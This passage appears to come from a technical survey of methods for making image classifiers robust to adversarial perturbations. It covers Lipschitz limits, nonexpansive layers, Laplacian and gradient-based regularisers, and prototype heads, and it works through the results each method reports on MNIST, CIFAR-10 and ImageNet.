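A slope limit alone is easy to satisfy by shrinking every output towards a constant. The score gaps then shrink too, and with them the safe radii. Suppose a network correctly classifies two inputs x₁ and x₂ of different classes, with score gaps m₁ and m₂. Qian and Wegman prove that

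m₁ + m₂ ≤ √2 · ‖F(x₁) − F(x₂)‖₂.

Large gaps therefore require the scores of different classes to be far apart. No nonexpansive layer can increase a distance, so later layers can't restore what an earlier one has lost. Qian and Wegman replaced two common operations that lose distance unnecessarily:

- ReLU maps both −3 and −1 to 0, so a distance of 2 disappears. Their two-sided ReLU outputs the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(x) − x. It maps −3 to (0, 3) and −1 to (0, 1), which are still 2 apart.
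- Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in a small window. If one image has four ones in the window and another has four zeros, the distance between them falls from 2 to 1. Norm-pooling outputs the L2 length of the window instead, so the distance remains 2.

They also added a term to the loss that rewards large score gaps. Their last change was to limit the slope of each class score separately instead of limiting the slope of all the scores together. This reduces the safe radius from m/√2 to m/2, but they found that it makes large gaps easier to achieve.

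An ablation study on MNIST removed one component at a time and measured accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 3, with 1,000 attack iterations.

| MNIST network | Average score gap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 2.8 | 20.3% |
| Without the slope limit | 68.3 | 0% |
| Without the gap term in the loss | 2.2 | 8.9% |
| Max-pooling instead of norm-pooling | 1.3 | 9.9% |
| Ordinary ReLU instead of two-sided | 2.5 | 15.1% |

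The network without the slope limit had by far the largest gap and no robustness. The other three networks kept the limit, but they had smaller gaps than the complete network and were less robust. Qian and Wegman couldn't obtain Parseval networks for a direct comparison, but they note that Parseval networks lack the gap term and both replacement operations.

### Accuracy and robustness of L2-nonexpansive networks

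Qian and Wegman ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner for up to a million iterations on MNIST and 100,000 on CIFAR-10. Against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the attack was strongest when run ten separate times for 1,000 iterations each.

| Network | MNIST, unperturbed | MNIST, L2 size 3 | CIFAR-10, unperturbed | CIFAR-10, L2 size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0% | 95.0% | 0% |
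| Mądry and colleagues | 98.5% | 7.6% | 87.1% | 8.7% |
| L2-nonexpansive | 98.7% | 20.1% | 79.2% | 10.1% |
| L2-nonexpansive, adversarially trained | 98.2% | 24.4% | 77.2% | 20.4% |

The comparison favours the nonexpansive networks, because Mądry and colleagues trained theirs against L∞ perturbations. Against L∞ perturbations of size 8/256, the nonexpansive CIFAR-10 networks were 32.3% accurate without adversarial training and 42.5% accurate with it. Qian and Wegman consider the second figure on a par with the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network.

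On MNIST, the accuracy of the Mądry network fell from 91.7% after 100 attack iterations to 7.6% after a million, while that of the nonexpansive network stopped falling after 10,000. Qian and Wegman attribute this stability to the guaranteed safe radius, but the guarantee is too small to explain it fully. The average gap is 2.8 on MNIST and 0.34 on CIFAR-10, which gives average safe radii of 1.4 and 0.17, while the attacks used perturbations of 3 and 1.5. Most of the robustness measured at those sizes therefore cannot be proved from the global limit.

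Qian and Wegman attribute the difference to lower slopes near the data, and they found evidence that adversarial training reduces those slopes further. At the first 1,000 MNIST test images, it lowered the average slope of the full score vector from 1.05 to 0.83. This slope can exceed 1 because the limit applies to each score separately. So networks with the same slope limit everywhere can still differ in α_lim at small radii.

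### The objection from class boundaries

Lassance and colleagues object that a global limit also flattens the function at the class boundaries, where its output has to change. They argue that L2-nonexpansive networks have low accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images because the slope limit conflicts with training images that are too close together.

The L2 distances between classes make this explanation doubtful, because they allow much larger score gaps on CIFAR-10 than the network learned. If each score has a slope of at most 1, two images 4.58 apart can both have a score gap of 4.58. The average gap on CIFAR-10 was 0.34, less than a tenth of that. On MNIST, where 95% of images are at least 4.06 from another class, the average gap was 2.8.

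An experiment with random labels also suggests that a slope limit needn't prevent a close fit. Qian and Wegman randomised half of the MNIST training labels. One nonexpansive network fitted 98.7% of the scrambled labels, with an average gap of 0.17 and a test accuracy of 79.0%. When they changed the loss to favour larger gaps, the network fitted only 59.8% of the labels, but the average gap rose to 0.58 and test accuracy to 96.0%. The best ordinary network reached a test accuracy of 88.3%. Images that are close together but have different labels can't all have large gaps, so favouring large gaps left many of the wrong labels unfitted.

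Huster and colleagues found a different problem with how networks enforce the limit. The function |x| has a slope of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). In L∞, the first layer has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 2, so the product of the layers' slopes is 2. They prove that no ReLU network can represent |x| with a smaller product in L∞. The gap between the product and the actual slope grows as a function changes direction more often, and the product grows without limit as a network approximates a sine wave over the whole line more closely. Limiting every layer's slope to 1 therefore rules out many functions whose actual slope is at most 1. Norm-pooling avoids the problem for |x|, because the L2 length of a single number is its absolute value.

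In experiments on MNIST, Huster and colleagues penalised the product of the layers' slopes. At first, a stronger penalty enlarged the certified region, but it lowered accuracy on unperturbed images and eventually stopped improving the certificates. The same happened on the training images, so the networks were too restricted to fit the data well.

### Certification in one pass

The main argument for a global limit is that certifying an input then takes only one forward pass. A local constant has to be recomputed for each input, and *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* notes that storing a separate bound for each example in a batch also takes more memory.

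*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a program that computes bounds for the differences between class scores once, after training, and stores them. The program can then use them to certify any output for any perturbation size. It doesn't reuse the slope estimates from training, because they may be too low. Similarly, the penalty in Parseval networks only encourages a slope of 1, so a certificate can't be based on that value.

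*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* also proves that using a global constant needn't make the certificates smaller. If a two-class network's local constants certify every point in a finite set at radius ε, then there is another function that makes the same predictions on those points and whose global constant certifies them all at the same radius.

The proof starts from the fact that certified points of different classes must be more than 2ε apart. If each input takes the class of its nearest certified point, every certified point is more than ε from the resulting boundary. The distance to that boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, is a score whose slope is at most 1 everywhere and whose absolute value exceeds ε at every certified point. The more gradual transition between the classes therefore does not reduce the certified radius.

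The theorem doesn't imply that training will find such a function, or that multiplying the layers' slopes will give a bound close to the function's true Lipschitz constant. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* acknowledges both problems, but reports that training for a small global bound made the bound far tighter than in ordinary networks. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) argues for using local bounds during training instead. Its bound accounts for how each ReLU layer interacts with the neighbouring linear layer near a given input, and is provably tighter than the global bound.

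## Laplacian networks: preserving distances between classes

Parseval and L2-nonexpansive networks limit how far apart a layer can move any two inputs. In *Laplacian Networks*, Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) proposed a regulariser computed only on training examples. It penalises how much the similarity between examples of different classes changes from one layer to the next. They published it a year before Definition 1, and they say in the 2021 journal version that early versions of this work inspired the definition.

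### Similarity between classes as a number

The regulariser treats each batch of training examples as a graph, in which every example is a point and weighted edges join similar examples. It builds a new graph from the outputs of each layer:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of examples. Lassance and colleagues mostly use the cosine of the angle between the two output vectors, which lies between 0 and 1 after a ReLU.
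2. Join two examples if either is among the other's k most similar ones. The matrix A contains the similarity of each joined pair and 0 everywhere else.
3. Add up the weights of each example's edges and put the sums on the diagonal of a matrix D. The graph's Laplacian is L = D − A.
4. For each class, form the label signal s, which is 1 for examples of that class and 0 for the rest, and compute sᵀLs.

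Multiplying out the last expression gives

sᵀLs = sum over all pairs {i, j} of A_ij · (sᵢ − sⱼ)².

The squared difference is 1 if exactly one of the two examples belongs to the class, and 0 otherwise. So sᵀLs is the total similarity between that class and all the others. Lassance and colleagues first called it smoothness and later label variation.

Suppose a batch has four examples, with 1 and 2 in one class and 3 and 4 in the other. The table gives their similarities before and after some layer.

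| Pair | Classes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | same | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 4 | same | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 1 and 3 | different | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 and 3 | different | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 4 | different | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 1 and 4 | different | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With k = 2, the graph contains every edge except the one between 1 and 4. Before the layer, the Laplacian is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
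| 1 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 1.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.9 | −0.8 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 |

For the first class, s = (1, 1, 0, 0) and Ls = (0.6, 0.8, −1.1, −0.3), so sᵀLs = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. This equals the sum of the three between-class edges, 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3. The second class also gives 1.4, because with two classes the between-class edges are the same for both. The formula printed in the 2018 paper sums over ordered pairs, which counts each edge twice and would give 2.8. This factor of two only changes the scale of the penalty's weight.

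### Penalising the change from layer to layer

After the layer, the label variation of each class is 0.3 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.7. The 2018 regulariser adds the changes for all classes and takes the absolute value, which gives |−0.7 − 0.7| = 1.4 for this layer. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a weight γ times the average of this quantity over successive ReLUs. The formula in the journal version takes the absolute value for each class before adding, so that a rise in one class can't cancel a fall in another, but the pseudocode in that version still adds the changes before taking the absolute value.

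Photographs of different classes can be quite similar, but near-one-hot outputs of different classes have a cosine similarity close to 0, so a trained network has to change the label variation somewhere. Lassance and colleagues want the similarity to fall gradually through the network, because a layer that suddenly pulls close examples apart can also magnify a small perturbation.

The penalty sums absolute changes, so it discourages a large total change and any reversals, but it doesn't favour a gradual fall over a sudden one. A drop from 1.4 to 0 in a single layer adds 1.4 per class, the same as seven drops of 0.2. Squaring the changes would favour equal steps, because the seven small drops would add 0.28 and the single drop 1.96. The penalty also leaves out changes before the first ReLU or after the last one. Still, when Lassance and colleagues plotted label variation against depth, averaged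 over 100 batches, it changed much less from layer to layer in the regularised networks.

### Differences from Parseval training

The 2018 paper lists three differences from Parseval networks. One is that the regulariser considers only pairs of examples from different classes. In the table, examples 1 and 2 move closer together, but their similarity doesn't enter the penalty because they belong to the same class. Lassance and colleagues leave same-class pairs unconstrained because forcing them to change slowly could prevent the network from training properly.

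The regulariser limits shrinking as well as stretching. A layer that pushes two classes together reduces the distance that a perturbation has to cover in later layers. The Parseval penalty also discourages weight matrices from shrinking distances, although ReLUs and the weighted averages in residual blocks still can. Lassance and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they describe Parseval networks as restricted to contraction.

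Finally, the limit applies to a total over many pairs, whereas a Lipschitz limit applies to each pair. Suppose a layer raises the similarity of examples 1 and 3 from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowers that of examples 2 and 3 from 0.5 to 0.4. The label variation stays at 1.4, so the penalty is zero even though examples 1 and 3 have moved closer together.

### Powers of the Laplacian

Lassance and colleagues also replaced L by a power Lᵐ. For m = 2, the label variation becomes sᵀL²s, the squared length of Ls. Up to sign, each entry of Ls is one example's total similarity to the other classes. The four-example graph gives 0.36 + 0.64 + 1.21 + 0.09 = 2.30, and more than half of this comes from example 3, which is the most similar to the opposite class. Squaring therefore gives more weight to examples near the other class. The exchange of similarity in the previous example also changes the value, but only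 from 2.30 to 2.28.

The motivation comes from signal processing on graphs, where the eigenvectors of L play the role of waves and the eigenvalues that of frequencies. The bandwidth of a label signal is the highest frequency it contains, and the expression

(sᵀLᵐs / sᵀs)^(1/m)

approaches it as m grows. Anis and colleagues had shown that, with more and more labelled points, the bandwidth converges to the highest density of data in the region where the classes overlap. Lassance and colleagues conclude that higher powers should measure class separation better. They also argue that the bandwidth shouldn't fall too fast during processing, since real classes overlap and a network that separates them completely has probably overfitted.

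That theorem concerns unlimited data, while the graphs in their experiments had 100 points. They chose the power m by testing 1, 2 and 3, and m = 2 usually came close to the best results. Using the whole batch as neighbours worked best, so the final method keeps every edge and needs no nearest-neighbour step.

### Reinterpretation through slope and radius

In the 2019 paper, Lassance and colleagues classify the regulariser as a local method that approximately limits the slope near the training examples. They consider a function that gives every training example its true label. Its slope between two examples of different classes depends only on the distance between them, so if the average distance changes little, the slope should change little.

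The journal version derives the regulariser from Definition 1 more formally. If a layer is α-robust at radius r, any two examples of different classes whose inputs are at most r apart have outputs at most α times as far apart as their inputs. Lassance and colleagues set α = 1 in every layer and conclude that distances between classes "should remain approximately constant on average throughout the network architecture".

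This condition is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. It restricts the slope only between examples, while α also depends on every other point in the ball. When r is smaller than the distance between the closest examples of different classes, the condition doesn't restrict the layer at all. For CIFAR-10 images, that distance is nearly seven times the usual attack size. The condition also applies to the worst pair, but the regulariser only uses a total over pairs.

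Two simple cases show that a small penalty puts no bound on α or on the boundary distance:

- A layer that multiplies its input by 10 has a slope of 10. It leaves every angle unchanged, so with cosine similarity its penalty is zero.
- Two networks can have identical activations at every training example, and so identical penalties, while one of them has a narrow spike 0.01 away from an example. If the spike raises a wrong class's output from 0 to 1, the slope from the example is at least 100 and the prediction changes within 0.01.

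Training never evaluates the network at perturbed inputs, so such a spike doesn't change the penalty. Any effect on slopes near the data has to come from how ordinary networks interpolate between examples, and only measurements can establish that effect.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Lassance and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network ten times with each method, using different random seeds and no data augmentation. The accuracies in the table are converted from the error rates in the journal version. The corruption tests apply 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. The PGD attack takes 20 steps within an L∞ distance of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255.

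| Training | Unperturbed | All corruptions | Gaussian noise | PGD (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.1% | 68% | 52% | 1.2% |
| Parseval | 89.7% | 69% | 50% | 1.7% |
| Laplacian | 86.8% | 69% | 61% | 5.2% |
| Both | 87.2% | 71% | 65% | 5.6% |

The regulariser's clearest gain was against Gaussian noise, where it added nine percentage points to ordinary training and 15 to Parseval training. Averaged over all the corruptions, it added only one point on its own. It made the network worse under fog, altered contrast and impulse noise, which sets some pixel values to their minimum or maximum. Lassance and colleagues note that these three corruptions move images furthest from the originals in cosine distance, and suggest that they fall outside the radius within which the method works.

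The paper emphasises a different measure, which divides each network's error on corrupted images by its own error on unperturbed ones. This ratio is about 2.3 for the regularised network, 2.7 for the ordinary network and 3.0 for the Parseval network. The measure makes Parseval training look harmful, although the Parseval network makes slightly fewer errors than the ordinary one on both corrupted and unperturbed images. Part of the regularised network's advantage comes from its higher error on unperturbed images, which increases the denominator.

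Results against adversarial examples depend on the strength of the attack. *Representing Deep Neural Networks Latent Space Geometries with Graphs* (Lassance, Gripon and Ortega, 2020) reports an accuracy under attack of 33.7% for ordinary training, 45.0% for Parseval training and 50.5% for the regulariser. In the journal version, combining the regulariser with Parseval training worked best against FGSM, a single-step attack. DeepFool, an iterative attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, gave a similar ranking on a tenth of the test images. Rosar Kos Lassance reports that the median perturbation DeepFool needed was 50% larger than for ordinary training and 12% larger than for Parseval training.

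Lassance and colleagues checked whether attacks had failed only because the gradients were uninformative. They computed FGSM images from an ordinary network and tested the other networks on them. The Parseval network classified 57.8% correctly, the regularised network 69.7% and the network combining both methods 75.4%, so the gains don't depend only on uninformative gradients. But PGD still caused errors on nearly every image, at less than a third of the usual perturbation size of 8/255.

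The regulariser also added little to adversarial training with PGD. At 8/255 it raised accuracy under PGD from 32.8% to 33.7% and left accuracy on unperturbed images at 76.4%. The improvement was much larger when 40% of the activations inside the network were randomly set to zero, with accuracy rising from 35.2% to 55.6%. So the method seems better suited to random disturbances than to worst-case ones. It took 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, while PGD training took 7.8 times as long.

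Results on other datasets were similar. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under FGSM rose from 20.5% to 23.0% with the regulariser, and to 24.4% with the regulariser and the Parseval penalty together. On the reduced version of ImageNet, the regulariser raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 36.8% to 37.4%, but the combination lowered it to 29.9%. Lassance and colleagues attribute the drop to difficulty tuning the Parseval penalty.

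It is unclear why the two methods often work well together. The 2019 paper suggests that Parseval training restricts the function everywhere, while the Laplacian regulariser preserves the structure around class boundaries. However, the combination did worse than the regulariser alone when Lassance and colleagues erased activations or stored the weights with only 5 bits. They suspect that contracting distances conflicts with preserving them.

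### Slopes measured near the training examples

The journal version directly tests the connection with Definition 1. Lassance and colleagues added 100 random perturbations to each of 1,000 training examples and recorded the steepest slope at each radius. The slope grew more slowly with the radius in the regularised networks than in the others. Parseval networks had a lower slope than ordinary ones at large radii, but their slope rose quickly close to the examples.

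These measurements are evidence that the regulariser reduces slopes in typical directions. They are probably loose lower bounds on α_lim, since 100 random perturbations cover very little of a 3,072-dimensional space.

The PGD results indicate how much steeper the worst direction can be. If a test image's correct class has an output close to 1, PGD has to lower that output to 0.5 or less to change the prediction, and it does so within a distance of 0.01. The slope from the image is therefore at least about 50, more than ten times the 4.7 needed to fit one-hot labels on CIFAR-10. PGD succeeded on most of the test images that the regularised network had classified correctly, so the regulariser leaves steep slopes close to much of the data.

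### Later uses of the graphs

Later work has mostly reused the similarity graphs for other purposes. In the 2020 paper, Lassance and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the graphs of a larger one. The small network's CIFAR-10 error was 9.71%, compared with 10.34% for ordinary training and 10.05% for a method that copies the distances between examples. They also trained a network to minimise the label variation of its outputs instead of cross-entropy. This raised the error from 5.06% to 5.63%, but corruptions increased the error by about 10% less than after cross-entropy training.

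*Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020) uses the same quantity to predict which trained networks will do best on new data. The thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) discusses the regulariser alongside Parseval networks and other methods for making networks smoother.

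## Penalties on the slope near training points

The Laplacian regulariser compares training examples only with one another, so it can leave a steep slope right beside one of them unpenalised. Other regularisers penalise the slope around each example. The simplest penalise it at the example itself, and this corresponds to Definition 1 in the limit as the radius r shrinks to zero. Others penalise it within a finite distance of the example, either by searching for the worst perturbation or by sampling random ones.

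### Gradient and Jacobian penalties

The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix with one row per class, and each row is the gradient of that class's score with respect to the input. A small perturbation ε changes the scores by about J(x)ε, so the steepest L2 slope from x approaches the spectral norm of J(x) as r shrinks to zero. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, add the sum of the squared entries of J(x) to the training loss:

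ordinary loss + (λ/2) · average over the batch of ‖J(x)‖_F²

The square root of that sum, ‖J(x)‖_F, is the Frobenius norm. It is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √C times as large, where C is the number of classes. With ten classes, it overstates the slope at the point by a factor of at most 3.2.

Computing the penalty exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues instead pick a random vector v of length 1 and compute the gradient of the single number v · F(x). The squared length of this gradient is on average ‖J(x)‖_F²/C, so one random vector per example gives an unbiased estimate. On MNIST, training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. The Frobenius norm fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while accuracy stayed at about 99%. Weight decay alone reduced the norm to 4.6.

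Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalise the gradient of the loss ℓ instead of the gradients of the scores:

ℓ(x) + (λ/2) · ‖∇ₓℓ(x)‖²

The penalty uses the L2 norm of the gradient for L2 perturbations and the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, for L∞ perturbations.

A small loss gradient doesn't imply a small Jacobian. The cross-entropy gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where J is the Jacobian of the class scores, p is the softmax output and y is the one-hot label. It almost vanishes when the network is correct and very confident, even if the scores change steeply with the input. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) describe an ordinary ImageNet network with an accuracy of 0.25% under ten steps of PGD. The L1 norm of its loss gradient averaged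 0.03 on images where the attack failed and 3,021 on images where it succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to 0%, so the images with small gradients were not robust either.

### A flat point beside a steep slope

Even a Jacobian of zero says nothing about the function a short distance away. Consider a network with one input and one output,

F(x) = ReLU(100(x − 0.01)) − ReLU(100(x − 0.02)),

and a training point at x = 0. The output is 0 up to x = 0.01, rises to 1 at x = 0.02 and then stays there. The gradient at the training point is zero, so a penalty on it is zero too. But the slope from 0 to 0.02 is 1/0.02 = 50, and with a threshold of 0.5 the class changes at a distance of 0.015.

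Finlay and Oberman point out that ReLU networks can rise this abruptly, and they derive a condition that accounts for it. Let m be the score gap of a correctly classified input, g the norm of the gap's gradient there, and ω(ε) the largest error of the linear approximation for perturbations up to size ε. The prediction can't change within ε if

m > ε·g + ω(ε).

In the example, the output must rise by m = 0.5 to change the class, and g = 0. The error at the training point reaches 0.5 at a distance of 0.015, so the condition gives the exact boundary distance. A gradient penalty reduces only g directly. For real networks, Finlay and Oberman estimate ω from samples, so the resulting radius is not certified.

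To train on ImageNet, they replace the squared L2 norm of the gradient with a finite difference,

((ℓ(x + h·d) − ℓ(x)) / h)²,

where d is the direction of the gradient and h a small step. This is a squared slope from x to a point at distance h, as in Definition 1, but for the loss and in one direction only. It also fails in the example, because a zero gradient has no direction. Training took about 50% longer than without the penalty.

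Definition 1 also depends on the training point where the slope is steepest, while these penalties average over all training points. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proposes a penalty on both the average and the largest gradient norm. According to the same paper, the largest gradient norm over the training data can greatly underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which depends on gradients everywhere.

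The activation function partly determines how far from a training point the penalty still controls the slope. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the L1 norm of the loss gradient in a Swin transformer, an ImageNet classifier with smooth activations. They compared this with adversarial training using three-step PGD, and measured accuracy under attack with AutoAttack in L∞.

| Training | Unperturbed | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
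|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty took 63% as much computing time as adversarial training. It falls short of adversarial training by 0.4 percentage points at the smallest perturbation size and by 4.5 at the largest. The gap grows as expected, because the penalty acts only at the training point itself. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that adversarial training might have done better at the two smaller sizes if they had trained for those sizes.

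On a ResNet-50 with ReLUs, the same penalty sharply reduced accuracy on unperturbed images and barely improved robustness. With smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs, it worked almost as well as adversarial training. A ReLU network's gradient is constant on each linear piece and jumps between pieces, so flattening the piece that contains an example doesn't necessarily flatten the next one.

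### The cross-Lipschitz regulariser

Predictions depend only on differences between scores, so a penalty on every score's own gradient restricts more than it needs to. Hein and Andriushchenko penalise the differences between the gradients:

Ω(F) = 1/(nK²) · Σᵢ Σ_{l,m} ‖∇F_l(xᵢ) − ∇F_m(xᵢ)‖₂²

Here n is the number of training points and K is the number of classes. The guarantee divides the winning class's lead over each other class by the largest gradient of that lead within a ball. Ω penalises the same gradients at the centre of the ball, averaged over all pairs of classes. Minimising cross-entropy favours a larger numerator, and adding Ω favours a smaller denominator.

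Suppose a network with one input x and two classes has score slopes of 11 and 9. The squared Frobenius norm of its Jacobian is 121 + 81 = 202, while Ω is (4 + 4)/4 = 2. Subtracting 10x from both scores changes no prediction and leaves Ω at 2, but it reduces the squared Frobenius norm to 2. In general, for K classes, Ω is 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average gradient from every row.

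Hein and Andriushchenko attacked three kernel classifiers on MNIST. The one trained with the penalty Ω was the hardest to fool, and its test error was almost the same as with the usual kernel regulariser. In networks with one hidden layer, Ω also improved the robustness guarantees and the resistance to attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the results were mixed, and the guarantees were not significantly better.

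Of the MNIST networks, the one trained with Ω had by far the largest local guarantee relative to its global one. Its slopes near the data were therefore unusually low relative to its global constant. Definition 1 permits functions like this, but a global limit rules them out. Training with Ω did not have this distinctive effect on CIFAR-10.

### Local linearity regularisation

A penalty can extend from the point to a ball by measuring how badly the gradient predicts the loss nearby. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define

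γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

By the triangle inequality, every perturbation in the ball satisfies

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

If the loss is the abrupt function above, γ(0.02, 0) is 1, so a penalty on γ detects the rise that the gradient misses. But γ is a fixed cap rather than a slope limit, so a change of that size could still occur very close to the example.

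Qin and colleagues add λγ(ε, x) + μ|δ′·∇ℓ(x)| to the loss, where δ′ is the perturbation at which the linear prediction is worst. They search for δ′ by gradient steps, as in PGD, but need only a few. When they instead trained a CIFAR-10 network adversarially with only one or two PGD steps, its loss became so irregular that weak attacks failed while a strong one reduced accuracy to 0%. With two search steps and a penalty on γ alone, accuracy under the strongest attack was 44.5%.

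On ImageNet at 4/255, the regularised network reached 47.0% accuracy under attack after training with two search steps, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30. Training took 7 hours instead of 36. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the regularised network reached 52.8% and adversarial training 49.8%. The advantage disappeared at 16/255 on ImageNet, where both methods were below 7% and the regularised network was much less accurate on unperturbed images. The regularised networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, because the method requires a smooth loss.

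### Sampling neighbours at a finite distance

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise slopes over a finite distance without searching for the worst one. They split the classifier into an embedding network φ, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, and a classification head, which assigns a class to that list. During training, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each training image xᵢ to obtain a neighbour yᵢ, with fresh noise for every batch. The penalty is

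Σᵢ max(0, ‖φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ)‖² − L²·‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖²).

A pair adds nothing to the penalty if its slope is at most L. With L = 0.5 and an input distance of 2, the embeddings can be up to 1 apart without penalty. If they are 1.5 apart, the pair adds 1.5² − 1² = 1.25. Training minimises cross-entropy plus λ times the penalty.

L therefore corresponds to the slope α, except that it applies to the embedding instead of the scores. The noise width σ corresponds more loosely to the radius r. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so noise with σ = 0.1 has an L2 length of about 0.1 · √784 = 2.8, and nearly all the neighbours are between 2.6 and 3.0 from the original. The penalty thus tests slopes in a thin shell, whereas Definition 1 requires the limit at every distance below r.

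### From the embedding to the input

A slope limit on the embedding is useful if the head tolerates small changes in the embedding. Suppose the head gives the same class everywhere within ε of φ(x), and φ has a slope of at most L from x. Khan and colleagues prove that the whole classifier gives the same class everywhere within ε/L of x. This follows because if ‖y − x‖ ≤ ε/L, then ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ ≤ L·ε/L = ε.

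The theorem, which they call "somewhat trivial", separates the task of the head from that of the network. Their condition on φ compares x with every other input, so it is Definition 1 with R = {x} and r = ∞. If the slope limit holds only within r, the same proof gives a radius of min(r, ε/L), except possibly at the edge of the ball.

The main head studied, generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), has one prototype image per class and chooses the class whose prototype is closest in the embedding. Moving an embedding by t brings it at most t closer to a wrong prototype and takes it at most t further from the right one. The prediction is therefore safe for moves up to ε, half the difference between the distances to the nearest wrong prototype and the right one. If those distances are 3 and 1, then ε = 1, and with L = 2 the safe radius in the input is ε/L = 0.5.

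A smaller L may not enlarge this radius because, as Khan and colleagues note, a tighter limit also shrinks the distances between embeddings, and therefore ε. Rescaling the embedding doesn't change ε/L, just as rescaling the scores doesn't change the safe radius.

### Three heads, three datasets and three attacks

Khan and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with an ordinary linear head, both with and without the penalty. They then froze each network and fitted two other heads to the same embedding, GLVQ and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which is fitted to give a boundary with a wide margin. They tested the six combinations of training and head on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes, with images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They used FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation that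 changes the class.

On MNIST, GLVQ trained with the penalty had about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.20 in L∞, while the accuracy of every network trained without the penalty fell almost to zero. Under FGSM at the same ε, GLVQ with the penalty had about 81% accuracy. The table gives its results on unperturbed images and under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| GLVQ head | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
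|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Average perturbation needed, without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average perturbation needed, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |

Only the MNIST gain is convincing. The Imagenette gain is within one standard deviation, and Khan and colleagues found that this attack's results for an unpenalised linear head changed from 0.36 to 0.46 between runs.

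The choice of head often mattered more than the penalty. Even without the penalty, GLVQ was generally more robust than the other heads on the same embedding. The slope of φ is the same for all these heads, so the difference has to come from how the head divides the embedding space. But the attacks maximised a different loss for GLVQ than for the linear heads, so the comparison may also reflect how well each attack worked.

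The SVM result fits the theory less well. The theorem applies in the same way to GLVQ and the SVM, yet the SVM gained much less from the penalty overall. With the penalty, though, it was the strongest under PGD on Imagenette. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the heads' robustness in the embedding instead of proving it. For the linear heads on CIFAR-10, they report a clear gain from the penalty at small perturbations in the results section but deny any gain in the discussion.

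### Sensitivity to the slope limit, the weight and the noise

Khan and colleagues set L = 0.032 and λ = 10 for the main experiments. Limits of about 0.7 or more had almost no effect, because ordinary training already kept the sampled slopes below them. The loss curve for L = 0.032 nearly coincided with the one for L = 0, where the penalty is just the squared distance between the two embeddings. At the chosen setting, L therefore hardly works as a threshold, and the weight λ largely determines how small the slopes become.

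The next table gives the share of sampled pairs whose slope exceeded L at the end of training, with accuracy on unperturbed images in brackets.

| λ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% (98.5%) | 100% (78.1%) | 98% (76.4%) |
| 10 | 25% (98.3%) | 95% (75.5%) | 55% (66.5%) |
| 100 | 4% (98.1%) | 40% (67.0%) | 13% (30.7%) |

At λ = 10, the average sampled slope was 0.028 on MNIST and 0.081 on CIFAR-10, about 2.5 times the limit. Enforcing the limit much more strictly reduced accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but by more than half on Imagenette.

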